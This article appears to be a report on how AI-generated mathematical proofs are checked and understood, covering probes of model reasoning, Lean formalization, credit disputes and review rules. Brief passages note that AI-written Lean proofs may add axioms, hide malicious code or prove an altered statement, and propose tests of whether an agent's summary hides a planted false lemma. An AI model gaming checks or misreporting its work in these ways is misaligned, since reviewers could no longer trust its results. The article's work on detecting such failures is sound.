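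On the circle with ten places, neighbouring places are 36° apart. The number 36 sits at place 6, or 216°, and 59 at place 9, or 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. But 95 and 85 share that position. They have separate positions on the circle with a hundred places, but its places are only 3.6° apart, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. Used together, the first circle fixes the last digit and the second separates 95 from 85. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same principle in a tiny network that learned only clock-style addition. One circle scores the neighbours of the right answer nearly as high as the answer itself, but several circles turning at different speeds together single it out.

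To test the idea, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model one number, inserted the internal state for a different number and measured how far the output moved towards the new sum. The real state moved it by 8.3 on their scale, and the idealized helix moved it by 7.2. When the task was multiplying by 1.5, the figures were 7.9 and 5.2, so the helix accounts for less of what the model does in that task.

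An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), concludes that attention layers, which move information between tokens, find the answer's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10, while the other layers estimate its size. In GPT-J, by contrast, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a few attention components mainly move the two numbers to the right place and the other layers do the adding. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues studied the same three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark later used, and concluded that the models rely on many rules of thumb in particular neurons rather than a definite algorithm.

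Some of these differences may arise because Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-J and a version of GPT-2 learned different methods. But two of the accounts disagree about the same three models. Those two could both be right if a network carries out the rotation with neurons that each look like a rule of thumb. In Anthropic's account the network looks up a memorized sum of digits, while in Kantamneni and Tegmark's it calculates a rotation. In both, the model does not carry a 1, so a model that says it used the schoolbook method is probably wrong about itself on either account. Researchers don't have two rival accounts to compare for how a model produces a proof.

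### Predicting errors from inside the network

A probe is a small program that reads the network's activations and predicts one thing, such as whether the answer is right, without explaining how the model reached that answer. Researchers train it on attempts whose outcome they know and test it on other attempts. The usual score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

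Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested probes on two small Qwen3 models that had worked on hard mathematics problems. On problems that the probe had not seen in training, it scored 0.81 for both models, well above chance. A program that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model doubled back and where its final answer appeared, scored 0.78 and 0.77. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided that a probe would have to score at least 0.05 higher than this program to count as using information from inside the network, and this one did not.

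The probe did worst on the kind of error that ruins proofs. To classify the failed attempts, the researchers had the model continue each one many times from different points. They counted an attempt as ruined by a particular step, such as a sign error, if the model could still reach the right answer from before that step but almost never from after it. With the larger model, the probe rated 81% of these attempts as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the failed attempts in which the model could still have recovered at every point.

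Finding the fatal step was even harder. These steps tend to come late, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that guesses a late step from the length of the attempt alone. A probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. The average of five such probes beat it, but only under one of two training settings.

A probe can also score highly without detecting reasoning. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that told three kinds of reasoning apart with 100% accuracy. Each kind of question had its own format, which the probe had learned to recognize. Jia and Mu's probes predicted with 99.9% accuracy whether the model would ignore, correct or follow a planted error, but accuracy fell to 75.0% after they replaced faulty labels.

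Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* that a model's activations show which reasoning steps matter for the answer better than its written words do. Probes could identify an important step before the model wrote the steps that followed, and different models largely agreed on which steps were important. A developer could use such a probe to direct a verifier to the crucial parts of a long chain of reasoning, even if the probe can't tell whether those parts are right.

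It is less clear how well probes work on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Subhnil and colleagues tested theirs on unseen problems, but only from the same two collections. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with a harder task, in which entrants predict whether a model that solved an olympiad problem will also solve variants of it, such as the same geometry problem with different side lengths. A model that reasoned soundly should solve them, while one that relied on a superficial pattern may fail. The organizers' probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures come from a small sample and varied a lot between test rounds.

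### From sums to proofs

The olympiad competition is the closest this work has come to proofs, but it still scores models on their final answers. Extending the work to proofs is difficult partly because of their length. Each of Anthropic's graphs explains a single token of output, and a proof such as the 166-page one on the Navier–Stokes equations contains many thousands of tokens. Researchers could in principle draw a graph for each token, but someone would then have to work out which graphs mattered.

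Anthropic's researchers also chose their examples from cases where the method had worked, and they report many others where it gave no satisfactory explanation. Reading a network's state does not give researchers control over it either. Jia and Mu tried to stop their model from following planted errors by pushing its activations in the directions their probes had found. At the strongest setting, this changed the outcome in about a quarter of those cases.

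Developers can already learn more about their own agents with the tests that change the text, which work on any model whose chain of thought they can read and edit. They could plant a false lemma in an agent's notes, see whether the final proof depends on it, and check whether the published summary mentions it. Outsiders can't run these tests for the October results because they have neither the model nor its raw chains of thought.

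## What is left for human reviewers to do?

Once a proof has passed every automatic check, people still have to confirm that it proves the intended theorem, judge whether it is new and who deserves the credit, find the idea behind it, and decide whether it is worth anyone's time. At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having the community digest it, and building it into theory and teaching. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, he said AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't manage the other three on their own. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) quotes Tao's preferred test, "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions".

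### Two proofs of one theorem

Someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem, and Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told the same symposium that this will remain a human job. Kevin Buzzard added that a lot of mathematics is still missing from the formal libraries. Agents therefore have to write new definitions, and a person has to read each one.

People also have to compare the formal proof with the paper, because anyone who wants to learn the method will read the paper. OpenAI released its 166-page Navier–Stokes proof with a Lean version. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem,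 but it does not cover the 166 pages that mathematicians are trying to understand.

### Who deserves the credit?

A proof can be correct and still add little. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao warns that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that people have never seriously studied many of the easier ones. If an agent solves a problem that has been open for 50 years, a specialist has to judge whether anyone had seriously tried to solve it.

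Mathematicians disagree about how to assign credit when an AI does some of the work. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes giving no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go to work such as choosing the problem, making the decisive observation, creating concepts and taking responsibility for the result. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, instead recommends crediting the expertise that people gain from independent proofs and partial progress, even when an AI has produced overlapping work.

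Suppose a doctoral student spends two years proving a theorem, and an agent proves it a month before she submits her thesis. Guo's rule would give her little credit for the proof, whereas the Harvard rule would recognize what she learned. Under Guo's rule, the same thesis would be worth even less next year, because AI tools can reproduce more every few months. The Harvard report also recommends giving less weight to being first, especially when AI tools can find the argument with little work, and more weight to turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics.

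Checking a proof cannot show whose ideas went into it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem when OpenAI announced its solution. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), they alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. An outsider could judge such a dispute only from records of the run, including the prompts.

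### The Riemann hypothesis: certain before anyone understood it

For most of history, people could check a proof only by following it, so the work that convinced them also helped them understand the result. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that software like Lean lets people be convinced without that understanding. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November, nobody had read all of it. Alpöge had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

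Tao thinks the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and on arithmetic geometry, which uses geometry to study equations in whole numbers. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing a guide to the proof with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages, but a central step still depends on 13 hypotheses that the guide does not prove.

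The code has become much shorter. Alpöge had said that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he said this was a joke and acknowledged that the code contains a lot of junk. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions produced with Claude. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, while the other has about 76,000, excluding comments and blank lines. Both prove the same results as the original. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version a day later, and the software found no errors.

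A reader who would finish the original in 603 days would finish the compact version in under three at the same pace. An agent can shorten a formal proof safely because the kernel rechecks each new version. But the result is still code, and a mathematician would learn very little from reading it at that pace. In WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London estimates that mathematicians working together could write the proof in under 10,000 pages, and possibly under 1,000.

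Even 1,000 pages would be a lot to check. Around the time of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil published a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, which also claims to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Vakil says people wrote it without AI and the mathematician Brian Conrad spent months examining it. According to Superinteressante, many experts still prefer to wait, because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed. Other mathematicians have gained less confidence in the manuscript from Conrad's months of reading than they gained in Alpöge's code from a few hours of computing.

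### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis: from 49 pages to half a page

OpenAI's October release included a result called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. The nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all have real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis puts every one of those real parts at exactly 1/2, while the quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that none exceed some fixed boundary below 1. kwnorton (2026) notes in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that one OpenAI manuscript sets the boundary at 7/8 and another at 11/12. Because the zeros are symmetric about 1/2, a boundary of 7/8 would still allow real parts anywhere between 1/8 and 7/8.

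The difference matters for the standard formula that estimates how many primes there are below a given number. Below 10⁸⁰, the true count has 78 digits. Leaving out smaller factors, the full hypothesis limits the formula's error to about 10⁴⁰, while a boundary of 7/8 limits it only to about 10⁷⁰. But before October mathematicians had no fixed boundary, and Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see one in his lifetime.

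A few weeks after OpenAI released its 49-page paper, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page. He also called OpenAI's quasi-Riemann papers horribly written and said any mathematics journal would reject them outright. Radziwiłł was well placed to shorten the proof because it used techniques he had developed with Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech. Half a page is probably enough for someone who knows those techniques, but not for a student. Keating also sees many familiar ideas in the proof, which he thinks people had lacked the courage or foresight to combine. But Keating's first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it works in a completely different way, so experts may need much longer to find its main idea.

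AI can help readers with this work too. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales starts on an AI paper by asking a model to explain the new ideas and the overall plan, then fills in the details himself. Tao used a chatbot in a similar way to study Alpöge and Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939.

### Choosing what to read

Experts take far longer to read mathematics than agents take to generate it. If one expert spent a week on each of the 372 families in OpenAI's October release, reading them all would take more than seven years. Agents can also be cheap to run on open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems in Lean for a few hundred dollars per problem.

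Someone therefore has to decide which results matter. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, Thomas Bloom first chose 68 of the 652 problems then open on his site for their mathematical interest and difficulty. Five AI systems then had $300 to spend on each problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). An expert had to choose the problems for this score to be meaningful, because a kernel cannot assess whether a problem is interesting.

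### Rules for authors, companies and conferences

Mathematicians have responded with several sets of rules. They are voluntary, apart from those of one conference.

A working group of 16 people published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) on 2 June, after eight months of drafting. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It calls on authors to do four things:

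- disclose which tools they used, in a separate section of the paper
- give precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs, to make reviewing easier
- take full responsibility for the correctness of the arguments and citations
- look for the sources that made a result possible, and say so openly if they can't credit them properly

It also suggests that mathematical organizations should require a human to describe the central arguments in AI results. An author who followed these rules would catch the made-up theorems that First Proof's referees found, because she would have to look up each one. The rules would help less with subtle errors, since an author can accept responsibility for a proof without being able to judge whether it is correct.

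The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence makes recommendations to companies instead of authors. OpenAI had approached some of its members about an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group of nine unpaid mathematicians with no power over any company. The group's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group would prefer companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If companies continue, it recommends treating results that somebody understands differently from results that nobody does.

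If a mathematician fully understands a result, the usual customs apply: a preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody understands it, the company should:

- search the literature for related ideas and cite them
- have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper
- deposit it in a repository that no AI company controls
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
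- formalize the proof as far as possible, with a challenge file for comparator
- explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve
- help pay for the work of understanding the proof, through existing nonprofit institutions

The list of failures would show an agent's success rate, and the challenge file would expose a proof of an altered statement. But none of this would have caught the October sign error in time unless the company had also formalized those manuscripts.

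Tao has highlighted the Erdős problems site's advice to formalize AI proofs in Lean, which catches invalid steps. He warns that a Lean proof written by an AI without expert supervision can still be worthless if it adds axioms, contains malicious code or proves a subtly wrong statement. According to the site's wiki, the literature may also already contain a solution, and people rarely report failures.

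STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has set binding rules for 2027. Each author may appear on at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose how. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives three reasons for the changes: a flood of submissions, more mediocre papers, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

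Authors must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them appears and explains the work. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

STOC lists 1,665 submissions despite the cap, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years and slightly more than the committee had expected without new rules. There might have been more without the cap, but it limits papers per author, not the number of authors. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members, so the videos are a quick way to find authors who don't understand their papers. However, a clear speaker can present a wrong proof, and an author could read out an explanation that a model wrote. Reviewers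 also can't ask questions during a recording, and asking questions is half of Tao's test.

### Burden or new era?

Many mathematicians think companies are passing work on to them through mass releases. Information Age quotes a mathematician who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. In The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, Leslie Ann Goldberg of Oxford warns that wrong drafts are easy to produce and that later results may build on them.

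Others are thrilled. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that a person who had proved the quasi-Riemann result would win "an instant Fields Medal", the most prestigious prize in mathematics (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*). An Anthropic researcher called the October release the most significant moment in mathematical history (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

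The two sides mostly agree that the theorems are important but differ over what they are for. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that 25 Fields medalists argued in an open letter in September that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Tao similarly says that success means helping people think and understand more clearly. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) gives a practical reason for this view. People who lack understanding can't work out which questions they need answered, so answers alone are of limited use even to those who care only about applications. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI also said at Stanford that nobody can outsource understanding.

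The optimists' strongest evidence is how quickly people and agents have simplified some of the proofs. Sernau's team cut the Riemann proof to less than half a percent of its original length within five days. But these were famous theorems, which attract experts with the right background, and most of the 372 families in the October release will attract fewer readers. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof (NPR, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

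Holding results back saves mathematicians from reading faulty proofs, but it also limits who can check them. In October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. It has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, and nobody else can check it until they are convinced that it is correct and release it. Publishing with clear labels may be a better compromise, especially if readers have a place to report errors. In November a group of mathematicians introduced MathHelm (2026), a forum for discussing AI-generated papers, and *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes a similar site where mathematicians could correct, attribute and validate such papers.

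### A review plan for three kinds of proof

The right checks depend on how much relies on the proof and whether it has a Lean version. The times in the table are rough estimates for someone who knows the subject.

| Proof | Checks, in order | Expert time | Main risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine lemma | Write the Lean statement, test examples, have an agent prove it, list the axioms | Under an hour | A slip in the statement |
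| Long paper without a Lean version | Read the main theorem, look up citations, run an AI verifier, read the crucial steps, get a second expert | Days to weeks | A subtle error that everyone missed |
| Famous conjecture proved in Lean | Compare with a trusted statement, rebuild in a sandbox, run a second kernel, compare with the paper, find the idea | A day or two to confirm it, months to understand it | A true theorem that nobody can explain |

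Suppose a mathematician needs the routine lemma that n³ − n is a multiple of 24 for every odd n. She writes the Lean statement before any agent starts, so that no agent can adjust it to suit a proof. A short program then tests it on a thousand odd numbers. If she had forgotten the word "odd", the program would soon have found the counterexample n = 2, where n³ − n is 6. Lean replaces negative differences of natural numbers with 0, but this doesn't matter here because n³ is never smaller than n. Once an agent has proved the lemma and `#print axioms` lists only the standard axioms, she doesn't need to read the proof.

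If the lemma uses definitions that Mathlib lacks, she can use an AI verifier instead. Suppose 90% of an agent's routine lemmas are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. Then about 1.2% of the accepted lemmas are wrong. But if her paper uses 20 of them, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 22%, so she should read the proofs of the lemmas her main theorem needs.

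When a long paper has no Lean version, the quickest checks come first because any of them can end the review. An expert spends an hour comparing the main theorem with the question posed, to catch papers that answer an easier question. An agent then looks up every cited theorem, and the expert confirms the ones that matter. If the result is already known, or nobody in the field is interested in it, she can stop here.

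Otherwise, a model rewrites the proof in blocks, and a verifier from another company reports specific errors for the expert to judge. She then reads the blocks that most others depend on and every passage that appeals to "standard arguments", since agents tend to rush the hard steps. A second expert does the same without seeing her notes.

Suppose 20 of 100 such papers contain a serious error and the verifier misses 40% of those, or 8 papers. The block method missed about the same share of errors in tests on published papers. If the experts then miss 4 of the 8, the accepted papers will be 80 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, so about 5% will be wrong. If the experts miss all 8, about 9% will be wrong. An author who relies on a theorem from one of these papers should say so in her own paper.

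When an AI agent proves a famous conjecture in Lean, reviewers first check that the theorem states the conjecture correctly. If Mathlib or Formal Conjectures contains a formal statement, an expert can compare it with the theorem in about an hour. Otherwise, several experts may need days to write and check one. The remaining steps take mostly computer time. One person rebuilds the project in a sandbox, and the comparator tool and an up-to-date second kernel check the exported proof. If the kernels disagree, the review stops, because the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed only with an outdated version of nanoda. If everything passes, mathematicians can safely use the theorem.

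If a paper accompanies the formal proof, it needs a separate review, because its argument may differ from the proof, as with Navier–Stokes. Agents can then shorten the code, and somebody can write a guide that lists its own gaps, as Rubinstein's does. The work is finished when a mathematician can give a talk about the proof and answer questions. Until then, others can cite the theorem but can't use the proof's methods on their own problems.
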